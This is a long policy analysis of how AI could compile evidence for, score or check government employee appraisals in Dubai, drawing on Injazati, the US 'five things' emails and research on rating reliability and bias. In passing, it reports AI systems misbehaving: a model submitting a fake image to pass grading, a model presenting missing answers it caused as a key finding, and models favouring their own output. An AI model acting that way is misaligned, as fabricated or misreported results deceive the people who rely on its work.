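Software must then determine whose achievement each record describes. An application may pass from a clerk to an engineer to a supervisor, while the case system stores only the name of the person who closed it. Crediting only that person is easy but often wrong. Splitting the credit equally gives someone who only signed the application as much credit as someone who spent a week analysing it. Dividing credit by logged hours is better where people log them honestly, but it rewards slow work. Asking everyone involved who did what is probably best for a large project,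 but it is far too much work for a thousand small cases. Under the UAE Cabinet's resolution on Injazati, line managers must measure and document each employee's individual contributions.

A language model could help most with matching work to targets, because it can read a project report and classify it under "moving procedures online". Someone would still have to define "online". If the public can download a form but must print and sign it, one manager might count the procedure as online and another might not. Useful work that nobody planned in January may not match any target, so the evaluation form needs a place for it. Injazati's year-end evaluation has a place for exceptional achievements.

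Software also has to account for whether a high number is good. If the specialist planned to answer requests in three days and took four, dividing four by three gives 133%, which would reward lateness. Injazati's users therefore have to check that each indicator is correctly set to "higher is better" or "lower is better".

Case counts need to be weighted for difficulty, as the permits in the two hypothetical offices did. A statistical model could estimate the weights from how long each type of case usually took, but the weights are only as good as the categories. If a supervisor always gives the angriest customers to the same patient employee, and the system has no field for that, the model will give those cases ordinary weights and the employee will appear slow.

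A language model could then draft a summary, with a link from each statement to the records behind it. For "moved 13 procedures online against a plan of 10", the links might open 13 launch notices. Language models sometimes write plausible statements that no record supports, and the links let a manager catch these. The links don't reveal projects missing from the summary, so the tool should also list the sources it searched and any records it couldn't match to a person.

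The last step, scoring, may not need AI, since Injazati's simple arithmetic is enough for targets. An AI system could also propose grades for behaviour based on colleagues' comments, or read the whole file and suggest a rating without a formula. Such a rating would be much harder to check, because the employee couldn't see which result had lowered it.

### How one missing project changes a rating

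Suppose the specialist's three targets are weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, and the specialist achieves 120%, 95% and 90% of them. The weighted total is 106.5%, which counts as "exceeds expectations" on the federal scale.

The target's 120% score is the average of two indicators. The specialist trained 55 colleagues to use the online forms against a plan of 50, which is 110%, and moved 13 procedures online against a plan of 10, which is 130%. Three of the 13 came from a project shared with another department, and the project file lists only that department's project manager. A system that relies on the file counts only ten procedures. It scores the second indicator at 100% and the target at 105%, and the total drops to 99%, or "meets expectations".

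| Target | Weight | Result with the shared project | Points | Result without it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move procedures online | 50% | 120% | 60 | 105% | 52.5 |
| Answer requests on time | 30% | 95% | 28.5 | 95% | 28.5 |
| Update manuals | 20% | 90% | 18 | 90% | 18 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **106.5** | | **99** |

Injazati would also count behaviour. With a behaviour score of 93% and the 70/30 split for specialists, the overall result would be about 102.5% with the project and 97.2% without it, so the missing project would still lower the specialist's rating by a level.

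All ten procedures in the incomplete record are real, and every link works. The specialist would probably spot the mistake at once, but a calibration committee that had never met the specialist probably wouldn't. The project manager in the other department gets the credit for all three shared procedures. Errors like this accumulate over the years because they keep moving credit from employees who help with other people's projects to those whose names are on the files.

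Finding the project doesn't settle how much credit the specialist deserves. If the two departments' employees share the credit equally, the specialist has 11.5 procedures and a total of 102.75%. Any share above about 27% would reach the 101% needed for the higher level, so the manager only has to establish that the specialist did a substantial part of the work, not whether it was 40% or 60%. The exact share would matter if the total were closer to a boundary.

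### Work that leaves no record

Some valuable work leaves no record for an AI system to measure. For example, a senior engineer might spend an hour helping a colleague and save them two days. The case system would show a fast result for the colleague and slightly less work for the engineer. If this happens every week, the most helpful person in the office can end up with one of the weaker records.

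Work that prevents problems is even harder to measure. An employee may notice before launch that a new form asks for the wrong document, and save thousands of applicants a second visit. If nobody had noticed, fixing the form later would have left records of a project, several meetings and probably a letter of thanks. A system that works from records would find plenty of evidence of the repair but almost none of the early warning.

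Asking people would recover some of this. Colleagues could name who had helped them each quarter. Employees could report problems they had prevented, with evidence that the risk was real, such as the faulty draft, the dated warning and the change that followed. The saving would still be an estimate, because avoided visits can't be counted directly.

These reports take time and favour people who are good at advertising themselves. They make most sense for a few large contributions a year, because writing an entry for every small favour would soon take more time than the favours themselves. A line manager who works near the engineer may already know about the advice, so any system should make it easy for managers to add what the software missed.

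### Work done with AI tools

Dubai wants employees to use AI, but their use of it makes the record harder to interpret. Al Bayan reported that the November forum discussed how legislation could support using such technology to organise employees' time and carry out their duties while protecting their rights.

Suppose an analyst agreed in January to write 20 briefing papers, a number based on how long they took without AI. A language model then halves the time each paper takes, and the analyst writes 40. Injazati doesn't cap target scores, so the analyst would score 200% on that indicator. A colleague whose department hasn't bought the software writes 20 equally good papers and scores 100%, so the difference in their scores comes mostly from access to the software.

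Changing the plan is the simplest remedy. Injazati lets employees amend their targets during the year if the nature of their work changes, provided the manager approves and the system records the change. A tool that halves the work seems to justify an amendment. But if targets rise as soon as somebody finds a faster method, employees have a reason to keep it to themselves. A government body could instead leave early users' targets unchanged until December, then set new plans for everyone in January and make sure they all have the tool.

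The number of papers an analyst produces is a poor measure of work once software can generate text so easily. The analyst should get credit for choosing the right question, checking the facts, correcting the draft and answering for the result, and should take the blame if the paper contains an invented figure. It shouldn't matter much who or what wrote the first draft if the paper is right and a director can use it.

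AI agents also make it harder to attribute work. An agent working under an employee's account can close cases overnight, and the case system will record them as the employee's own. Giving agents separate identifiers would show which cases they handled, but somebody would still have to decide how much credit an employee deserves for setting up an agent and checking its work.

An employee might use one language model to describe the year's achievements, and the employer might use another to summarise that description. A polished account could then pass through both models without anyone checking that the work took place, unless the summary links to the original records and somebody opens them.

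### Compiling, scoring and checking

A government body could use the same records to compile evidence, score employees or check managers' ratings. These uses give software very different amounts of power, as the example of the specialist's missing project shows.

| Use | What the software produces | Who decides the rating | What happens to the missing project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling evidence | A summary with links | The line manager | The employee or manager can add it before the rating |
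| Scoring the employee | A rating | The software, unless a person changes it | The 99% stands unless somebody objects |
| Checking managers' ratings | A list of ratings that look inconsistent | The manager and the reviewers | The software queries the manager's 106.5%, because the records support only 99% |

Using AI to compile evidence leaves the manager with the most control, although software that chooses what appears on the first page still influences the rating. Letting the employee correct the summary before the manager reads it would reduce that influence. The employee may know about a shared project that the summary omits, and adding it at that stage is easier than overturning a rating later.

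A manager with 30 employees and a deadline may accept most of the software's proposed scores, even if the rules leave the final decision to the manager. A government body could check for this by counting how often managers change the proposed scores. If they almost never do, either the software is remarkably good or the managers have stopped checking.

Software can check managers' ratings after they are made. Suppose two managers each have ten employees, and recorded results in both teams average about 100%. One manager rates six people as exceeding expectations and the other rates only one that highly. Software can quickly flag that difference, and a language model could also look for written comments that contradict a rating. Neither tool can determine whether the first manager is generous, the second is strict, or the first team did a lot of work that wasn't recorded, so a reviewer has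 to ask.

Such checks could be useful in calibration, because senior officials can't read every file closely. Under Injazati, the calibration committee reviews at least the employees rated 1 or 5, and each body can add other groups, according to FAHR's FAQ. A body that reviewed only the required groups would miss mistakes at the boundary between "meets" and "exceeds", where the specialist's case falls. Software could compare all the files, but it should look for ratings that seem too low as well as too high, or it will mostly lower ratings.

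The first use is the closest match for Al Falasi's hope that AI can better document achievements. According to Khalil, Al Falasi also spoke of AI providing more accurate tools for dealing with employees' productivity, which could mean anything from a chart for the manager to an automatic score.

### The American "five things" emails

On Saturday 22 February 2025, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) emailed federal employees to ask what they had accomplished the week before. According to *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?* (Ezell, 2025), OPM asked them to reply with "approx. 5 bullets" by the end of Monday, copy their manager, and leave out classified information, links and attachments.

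OPM was acting at the direction of Elon Musk, then the leading figure in a cost-cutting initiative called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Musk wrote on X that failure to reply would count as a resignation, but the email contained no such threat, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM sends "What did you do last week?" email*.

Three people with knowledge of the system told NBC News that a language model would read the replies and determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". They said this was why the email ruled out links and attachments. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, which carried the report, added that OPM hadn't immediately said whether people would review the replies too. Musk denied that a language model would process the replies, according to Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's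 responses*. It is unclear whether the plan went ahead.

The rules changed before the first deadline. OPM told agencies on the Monday that replies were voluntary. Some agencies, including the FBI and the State Department, told their staff not to answer. The health department first told employees to reply, then warned them that "malign foreign actors" might read what they wrote. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency sent their staff sample replies, so a language model that assessed the answers would partly have been assessing the managers' writing.

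Charles Ezell, OPM's acting director, issued guidance the same day telling agencies to review the replies and consider making such lists part of their regular reporting. He let agencies decide how to handle people who didn't answer. A second email on 28 February made the request weekly. Musk said at a cabinet meeting that the first email was a "pulse check review", not a "performance review", according to NBC Washington.

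Although the lists were short, Fortune (2025) reported that the request could take up hundreds of thousands of working hours. If a million people each spent 15 minutes on a reply, that would be 250,000 hours a week. Straight Arrow News' *White House ends Musk, DOGE demand that federal workers justify their jobs* reported that some employees had "zero idea" what happened to their answers, while DOGE staff said the emails could inform later decisions about layoffs.

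Scott Kupor, who became OPM's director in July, called the processing of replies "very manual" and "not efficient", according to KSL's *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email*. This suggests that a language model wasn't doing most of the reading, though OPM may have used one for some of it. In August OPM told agencies that it would neither manage the process nor use it internally. CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees* reported Kupor as saying that managers were responsible for knowing what their teams were doing and had other tools for it. FedScoop reported that OPM was turning to helping agencies with their own performance management.

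OPM later changed its appraisal rules, though the change has little to do with evidence. Kupor (2026), in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*, announced that from 6 August 2026 OPM could require agencies to follow a standard distribution of ratings. The previous rules had banned forced distributions, which work like Injazati's quotas.

The American lists were a poor way to document achievements, with or without AI. They had no agreed targets to compare the work with and no adjustment for difficulty, and the ban on links and attachments removed the easiest way to check a claim. A language model could judge little from five sentences beyond how plausible and well written they were. Their reported purpose also differed from an appraisal's, since a person can do excellent work in a job the government no longer needs. Dubai could avoid most of these faults by starting from agreed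 targets and telling employees in advance what the records are for.

### Employers that let managers draft with AI

The American bank JPMorgan Chase decided in 2025 to let managers use AI to help write performance reviews. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) described this as relief from one of the tasks that bosses most dread. Executives and management experts thought AI could save time and give employees more useful feedback, but warned that relying on it too much could produce "workslop", polished text with little substance.

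International Accounting Bulletin reports that staff at Boston Consulting Group draft reviews with AI, and that JPMorgan's internal chatbot writes reviews from the user's prompts. The facts in a JPMorgan review therefore still come largely from the person typing. If a manager forgets a shared project, the chatbot has no obvious way to add it, and the review may read so well that nobody notices the omission.

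JPMorgan lets managers use AI to help write performance reviews but not to assign scores or decide pay, and warns in its guidelines that the technology is "not a substitute for human judgment," Carrier Management (2025) reported. The ban is harder to enforce than to state, because a manager can ask a chatbot what rating a draft deserves and then enter the number by hand. Many managers elsewhere were already using AI for reviews under their own rules, so staying silent would not have kept AI out of an employer's reviews.

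### AI in the UAE's own systems

Injazati is the closest government example to what Dubai is studying. FAHR launched it on 8 December 2025 as an "AI-powered" performance management system, after a pilot and consultations with federal bodies (FAHR, 2025). The announcement gives no results from the pilot.

In FAHR's guides, the AI has a limited role. Employees can write their own targets and indicators or take them from AI, a bank of goals or their organisation's operational plan. At the end of the year, if a manager changes a result, for example from 13 procedures to 10, the software immediately recalculates the score. Managers can also replace the behaviour grades employees proposed for themselves. FAHR promises personnel departments "AI-powered insights" but doesn't explain in its announcement what these are.

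Even AI that only drafts targets can influence ratings months later. If it tends to suggest targets that are easy to count, such as the number of documents or meetings, employees may spend the year working towards the wrong ones. The manager can prevent this by rejecting a poor target in January, when it is easy to change.

The federal government also uses AI to measure its own performance, rather than to appraise employees. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches Proactive Government Performance System* (2025) describes a system, launched in July 2025, that uses AI to analyse data and turn national goals into measurable results.

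Digital Dubai held a workshop with DGHR in October 2026 on "assistive" and generative AI in government personnel systems, according to Al Bayan. Khalifa Al Marri, who runs shared government services at the Digital Dubai Government Establishment, wanted to move from exploring possibilities to choosing practical uses that government bodies could apply and expand. He said the technology should simplify procedures and free employees for more valuable work. DGHR's Iman bin Khatam also wanted AI to shorten work cycles.

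The published account doesn't list any of the existing uses or the priorities participants chose. Compiling evidence for appraisals would fit what both officials asked for, but so would answering questions about leave or processing a transfer. If Dubai gave all its government bodies one shared appraisal tool, a fault like the one that hid the specialist's project would affect all of them at once, though a single correction could also fix it everywhere.

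## Would AI ratings be more accurate than managers' ratings?

Managers' ratings could be much more accurate, since two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. AI can probably help assess results that somebody can check, such as whether a procedure went online. The evidence is mixed for quality of work, leadership and cooperation. In some experiments, language models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but in others they agree much less. Most of these experiments used short exercises or single documents, which are easier to judge than a year of someone's work.

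### How far managers agree

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies of how consistently people rate job performance, both overall and on ten specific aspects. When two supervisors rated the same person's overall performance, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.52. A correlation of 0 means the ratings are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Colleagues who rated one another agreed even less.

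Suppose two supervisors know the same 100 employees and each picks 20 for a high rating, the normal limit for Injazati's top two levels. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.52 and follow a bell curve, about nine employees would be on both lists, compared with four if the supervisors picked at random. More than half of the employees rated highly by one supervisor would not get a high rating from the other.

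*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) investigated where such differences come from. It used two sets of data, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers, each rated on three aspects of performance by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. This allowed the researchers to separate what the raters agreed on from each rater's own tendencies, such as general strictness or letting one strength influence every rating. These tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in the first set and 53% in the second, while the performance of the person being rated accounted for 21% and 25%. The ratings were meant to help managers develop, so the shares could differ where a bonus depends on the result.

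Other researchers object that a rater who disagrees with the rest may know something they don't. The review *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates have different and perhaps equally valid views of a person. For example, a director sees an employee's finished report, while the team sees how the employee behaved when the deadline slipped. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* also argues that the rater's position is important, whereas Scullen and colleagues had found that it mattered little.

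Two supervisors of the same employee can also see different parts of the job. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* raises this objection to the figure of 0.52, which counts every difference between supervisors' ratings as error. As a rough illustration, if a quarter of the remaining 0.48 came from real knowledge of the employee's work, the reliability would be 0.64, which is still not high for a number that can decide a promotion. AI that replaced the manager's view would remove the manager's private knowledge as well as any prejudices.

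### Why a consistent rating can still be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same work agree. Validity is the degree to which a rating reflects the performance it is meant to measure. A count of the emails an employee sends is very reliable, since any two programs will get the same total, but it has little validity as a measure of performance.

Averaging several independent ratings makes the result more reliable. If one rating has a reliability of r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

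r_k = k r / (1 + (k - 1) r)

A reliability of 0.5 means that half of the variation in ratings comes from performance and half from error. Averaging the ratings of three such managers cuts the variance of the error to a third, because one manager's generosity partly cancels another's strictness. The variance from performance stays the same, so it is now three times that from error, and the reliability rises to 0.75. Each additional rater improves reliability by less, and reaching 0.9 would take nine raters.

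The formula works only if the raters' errors are independent, and three runs of the same language model don't meet that condition. Suppose a model's ratings contain as much error as a manager's. Four fifths of that error comes from a consistent bias, such as giving too much credit for long reports, and the rest varies randomly between runs.

| Rating | Reliability, judged by repeating it | Share of variation that reflects performance |
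|---|---|---|
| One manager | 0.50 | 50% |
| Average of three independent managers | 0.75 | 75% |
| One run of the model | 0.90 | 50% |
| Average of three runs | 0.96 | 54% |

Repeating a rating means asking different managers or running the model again. A single run of the model is no more accurate than a manager, although the model looks far more dependable. Even a thousand runs would raise the share in the last column to only about 56%, because every run rates the same long reports too highly.

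Viswesvaran and colleagues found that one supervisor's ratings were always more consistent with each other than with a second supervisor's. They warned researchers against using a single supervisor's consistency as a measure of agreement between supervisors. A company selling appraisal software could make the same mistake by advertising how rarely its scores change.

Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and those errors appear to overlap. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) had models judge whether themes fitted survey comments. The models matched a human rater 76% to 79% of the time and one another 74% to 91%. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found a clearer pattern in the grading of graduate students' English essays, where models agreed with one another much more than with the human graders.

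The models probably agreed so closely because they had something in common that the human graders didn't share. If the models were all accurate and the people were erratic, each grader should have agreed with the models at least as well as with another grader. But for the essays, graders almost always agreed better with each other than with the models. A government body that asked three models for a rating would therefore have fewer than three independent opinions.

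### Results that somebody can check

Software has an advantage in measuring results such as the number of requests closed within three days. If the records are complete, it can apply the same definition to every employee, and it doesn't need to judge quality.

Work that passes a check may still not be good. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looked at AI-written solutions to SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks that automatic tests grade. Maintainers, who decide what code a software project accepts, would have rejected many solutions that passed the tests. They also approved only 68% of a comparison set of human-written solutions that the projects had already adopted, so the researchers adjusted the results for this inconsistency.

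AI graders can be less accurate when the work is complicated. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, runs the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it, according to CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

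CAIS also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI graders adjusted to match people's verdicts on older models. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan reported in *The Great AI Worker Ranking* (2026) that these graders overstated the success of a newer model, GPT-5.5, nearly threefold, though they still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape.

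These graders judged work done by AI rather than by employees, but the same pattern of errors would matter in an appraisal. Scores that are too high but in the right order could still help a committee decide who gets a limited number of high ratings. They would be much less useful with a fixed boundary such as Injazati's 101%, because employees who had only met expectations would cross it.

Models also tend to be weaker at work that requires judgement. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. The two best models met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff. By then, though,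 one of them made basic charts well enough for Epoch to drop that task from the test and partly automate the work.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Software that rates employees could make a similar mistake by assuming that work missing from the records wasn't done.

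### Quality, leadership and cooperation

Of these experiments, the one in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a real appraisal. It compared models' scores for published articles with ratings from a department's internal review, a type of review that can support decisions on appointments and promotions. The models predicted the experts' ratings moderately well, but they could do so from the title and abstract alone. The researchers concluded that the models were guessing at quality rather than evaluating it, and found the experts' written reports more insightful.

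A guess of this kind can look accurate on average. If employees in a well-run department usually get high ratings, a model could predict many of those ratings from the department's name alone. It would be least accurate for the people who most need an individual appraisal, such as an excellent employee in a weak department.

Several experiments have tested the skills that a manager would assess under "behaviour". *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) used conversations designed to assess conflict resolution and project management. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The kappa between two human experts was 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice in applying the same standards. A language model agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other.

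*CLARA* (2026) reported a similar result for collaboration, scored out of 100. The model's scores differed from the human average by 8.79 points, while individual people's scores differed from each other by 10.25. But the model's scores were closer to the middle of the scale. Its scores for handling conflict had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12.5 points, compared with 19.4 for the human raters. For compatibility, the figures were 5.5 and 11.4.

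Rating employees near the middle of the scale helps avoid large errors but makes exceptional employees hard to identify. A program that gave everyone the average score could have a fairly small average error, but its ratings wouldn't help a committee decide who deserved promotion. Any test for Dubai should therefore measure accuracy separately for employees near the top and bottom of the scale.

The comparison in *CLARA* also favours the model a little, because an average of several people's ratings is a steadier standard than one person's. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) is a more extreme case. Its 16 experts rated answers to management problems, and the average correlation between any two of them was just 0.158, yet a language model followed their average ranking fairly closely. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 16 raters who agree that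 little have a combined reliability of about 0.75, so their average is far more reliable than any one expert's scores. A typical expert might also have followed that average fairly well.

A fairer method compares every rater, human or machine, with the average of all the others. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) did this for communication skills in clinical training. GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.76 with the human consensus, which put it third among six sources of ratings. This is good evidence that a model can match trained raters on a well-defined skill. But the researchers had chosen GPT-5.4 from several models because it performed well against human ratings, so the result may be slightly too favorable.

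*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found a very different result for business documents. Eight trained people worked in pairs to grade documents from a field experiment, without seeing the language model's scores. Both members of a pair graded 61 documents. The human raters agreed only modestly with each other, with a weighted kappa (a version that penalises large differences more than small ones) of 0.21. Weighted kappa between the model and the human raters was −0.40 and −0.21, worse than chance. The model's scores were too high, but that alone would not normally push kappa below zero, so the model probably also ranked the documents differently.

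The accuracy of AI ratings depends heavily on the task and instructions. Bavaresco (2025) also found, using more than 70,000 test items with human judgements, that models matched people well on some tasks, such as judging whether an answer followed instructions, but performed inconsistently overall. Asking them to reason step by step did not reliably improve their performance. Some of the models in such research are out of date, and newer ones may do better. But a good result in clinical training would be weak evidence for a tool that rates policy advisers, especially because the training exercises gave raters nearly all the information they needed, while much of a year's work leaves no record.

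### Bias in AI ratings

A language model's rating can depend on who did the work. *Prestige over merit* (2025) tested models on more than 1,000 economics papers and found that they could tell good papers from weak ones, but still rated the same papers higher under the names of prominent male authors and elite institutions than without names. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that models reviewing research favoured prestigious institutions, senior researchers and people with long publication lists, and that these details could turn a rejection into an acceptance. In government, a senior grade or a well-known department could have a similar effect, so it makes sense to remove both from a file before a model reads it.

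Gender bias is harder to predict. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all favored female candidates, but it also notes contrasting results. The direction of the bias may depend on the framing of the task and the wording of the job descriptions. A government body would therefore have to test the exact tool and instructions it planned to use, and retest them after each change, rather than add a fixed number of points to one group's scores.

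A transcript can still show signs of someone's background after names are removed. *Invisible Filters* (2025) compared anonymised interview transcripts from India and the United Kingdom. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 both gave the Indian speakers lower scores for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. The Indian speakers' median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75, and the British speakers' from 2.75 to 3.25. Different people gave the interviews, so the gap alone does not prove that the scores were unfair. It is still a concern for Dubai, whose government employs both citizens and foreigners, because a model may give higher scores to people who talk about their achievements in a familiar way.

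The language of a file could also affect an AI's rating. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) lists performance reviews among the most important uses of language models and reports that gender bias can be stronger in some languages than others. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models in 12 languages on six workplace topics, including male and female leadership and older and younger workers. However, it measures a model's general preferences, not whether the model rates a particular employee's work correctly.

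For Dubai, the important comparison is between Arabic and English. DGHR could take 100 descriptions of achievements, have each translated into the other language, and have the model score every version separately. Half the originals should be in Arabic and half in English, since a translation may read less naturally than an original. If the English versions scored three points higher on average, an employee who wrote in Arabic could get 99% and a colleague with the same achievements who wrote in English could get 102%, putting them on opposite sides of Injazati's boundary for "exceeds expectations".

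Writing style could also skew AI ratings, now that employees can use AI to describe their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that in a newer round of Epoch's tests, none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) described a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues that found greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse.

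Epoch's finding is troubling because the models chose their own work even though the human work was better. Preferring their own work wouldn't necessarily have been bias if it had been better. The finding doesn't establish that AI-polished appraisals would get higher ratings, because an employee's achievements are different from a model's output, even if a model wrote the description. A government body could easily test this by having the model score the same achievements twice, once in the employee's own words and once as rewritten by AI. It could also reduce the risk by asking the model to extract dates and results before scoring, and by using a different model from the one employees write with.

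### More raters and clearer targets

A second human rater is an alternative to AI. If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for the average of two supervisors' ratings and 0.76 for the average of three. If each extra rating took half an hour, a second rating for everyone in a government body with 200 employees would take 100 hours a year. It is difficult to find a second rater who knows the employee's work. A director who has only read the line manager's notes will repeat the manager's mistakes. The head of another department who worked with the employee on a project may have seen something the manager didn't.

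Clearer targets, such as an agreed definition of "online", would help both human and AI raters. A language model could point out vague targets in January. Clear wording helps less with rating leadership or cooperation, although managers can agree on examples of good and poor behaviour.

AI could also serve as the second rater, provided its errors differ from the manager's. If the AI's and the manager's ratings each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, the average has a reliability of 0.67, as with two managers. If the model relies heavily on the manager's notes and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a reliability of only 0.57. The model should therefore work from the original records and rate the employee without seeing the manager's proposed rating.

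DGHR could compare the options on a few hundred past appraisals before changing anything. For each employee, two people other than the line manager who know the work would rate it independently, and the average of their ratings would be the standard. Researchers could then measure how close the line manager, another human rater and the model each came to that standard, especially around the boundary between "meets" and "exceeds". If the other human rater did as well as the model, the government would have little reason to use software to score its employees.

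## Would AI reduce disputes, and how would employees respond?

AI could prevent many arguments about what an employee did during the year. It would prevent far fewer about how much that work was worth, and it could start new ones by exposing ratings that managers had inflated to avoid conflict. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of disputes before and after an employer introduced AI appraisals, so the evidence is indirect. On average, people consider algorithms less fair than human decision-makers, but those who expect a manager to be biased against them tend to prefer the algorithm.

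### The case for a shared record

Khalil reported that Al Falasi hoped AI would reduce points of disagreement, not end disputes altogether. A reduction is quite plausible for disagreements about facts.

An inspector might stand in for an absent supervisor for three weeks in February and get a new manager in June. In December, the new manager would have only the inspector's word for what happened in February. If software had drafted an entry each month from rosters and case files, and the inspector and the manager at the time had both confirmed it, the new manager could read the February entry.

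A shared record also makes favouritism harder, because a manager who wants to reward a friend can't as easily ignore everyone else's successes when they are on file. It can help honest managers too, since they tend to remember recent work better than work from early in the year. An employee who learns in April that a project looks late can still explain the delay or change the plan.

A manager with a notebook could do all this without AI. But monthly notes on 20 employees come to 240 entries a year, which would take 60 hours at 15 minutes each. If AI drafted the entries and the manager spent five minutes checking each one, the work would take only 20 hours. That saving is the best argument for AI here, because records can help settle disputes only if managers keep them.

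### Disagreements that records can't settle

The inspector and the manager may agree on what happened in those three weeks but disagree on whether covering for the supervisor mattered more than the 40 missed inspections. They may also agree on who wrote a report but not on whether it was good. Agreeing in January on how much each duty counts and looking at examples of good reports would narrow these disagreements, but a more complete file in December wouldn't.

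Other disputes are partly about facts. If a project finished a month late because of a supplier, records can show when the goods arrived, but not whether a more persistent employee would have got them sooner. The two sides may therefore argue just as hard with better evidence. Better records also can't increase the number of high ratings available where a government body limits them.

DGHR's two hopes, greater accuracy and fewer disagreements, can also conflict. A manager who dislikes confrontation can avoid it by rating everyone generously. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes a controlled experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys on algorithms that recommend ratings. When managers could choose whether to follow the recommendations, they protected their relationships with employees, and the bias the algorithm was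 meant to remove came back. The title of the researchers' paper, *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, suggests that managers resisted lower ratings most.

No published figures show whether Dubai's managers inflate ratings. If they do, an accurate tool would lower some ratings and probably cause more disputes, at least in its first years. If managers could ignore the tool, they could avoid those disputes, but the ratings would be no more accurate than they are now.

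A manager could also tell an unhappy employee that the software decided the rating. This might well reduce disagreements with managers, but only because the employee would have nobody to argue with. The number of grievances by itself is therefore a poor measure of success, because it also falls when people give up complaining.

Before it buys or builds an AI tool, DGHR could sort past grievances by subject to estimate how many the tool might prevent. If 60 out of 100 were about facts and better records would have prevented two thirds of those, there would have been 40 fewer grievances. If only 20 were about facts, the same tool would have prevented about 13.

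### How fair people consider algorithms

The best-known experiments on this question predate today's language models. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) proposed that people find algorithms unfair because they expect algorithms to reduce a person to numbers and ignore the context. In each experiment, participants read about a way of making personnel decisions and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

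In the first study, 199 working adults read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Their fairness ratings averaged 4.92 when managers made the choices and 4.21 when an algorithm did, a gap of half a standard deviation. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership.

The gap was much smaller among 1,654 employees of a large private university, who read about a possible new process for deciding raises, promotions and layoffs. Those who read about a human team gave it an average score of 3.52, and those who read about an algorithm gave it 3.35, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. If you picked one employee at random from each group, the one who had read about the human team would give the higher score only about 53% of the time.

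The factors used in the process mattered more than who ran it. Fairness averaged 3.58 for a process based on leadership, attitudes and potential, and 3.30 for one based on profitability, hours and completed projects. A government body that started rating employees on hours and project counts might therefore annoy them even without AI.

The gap remained in another experiment, even though the 197 students in it read a detailed description of the performance review, in which employees could record a video to put their results in context. The students rated the review at 4.35 if a manager conducted it and 3.87 if an algorithm did.

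In the most useful experiment for DGHR, 189 people rated the fairness of different ways to set annual bonuses. In one version, an algorithm set the bonuses and the human resources team could adjust them by up to 10%. In another, the team decided and could consult an algorithm. Processes driven mainly by people scored about half a standard deviation higher for fairness than those driven mainly by an algorithm, even when the team could make small adjustments to the algorithm's decisions. Employees would probably accept a rating more readily from a manager who reads an AI summary than from one who adjusts an AI score.

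These participants were reacting to short descriptions, and nobody's pay was at stake. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studied people doing their actual jobs. A large financial services company randomly assigned 265 new employees, who phoned customers about overdue payments, to receive daily feedback from an AI system or from experienced managers. It also told each employee that the feedback came from AI or from a manager, regardless of the actual source, so about half were misinformed. The experiment lasted a month, and each employee made 100 calls a day.

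| Average daily collections, in local currency | Employees told that it came from AI | Employees told that it came from a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

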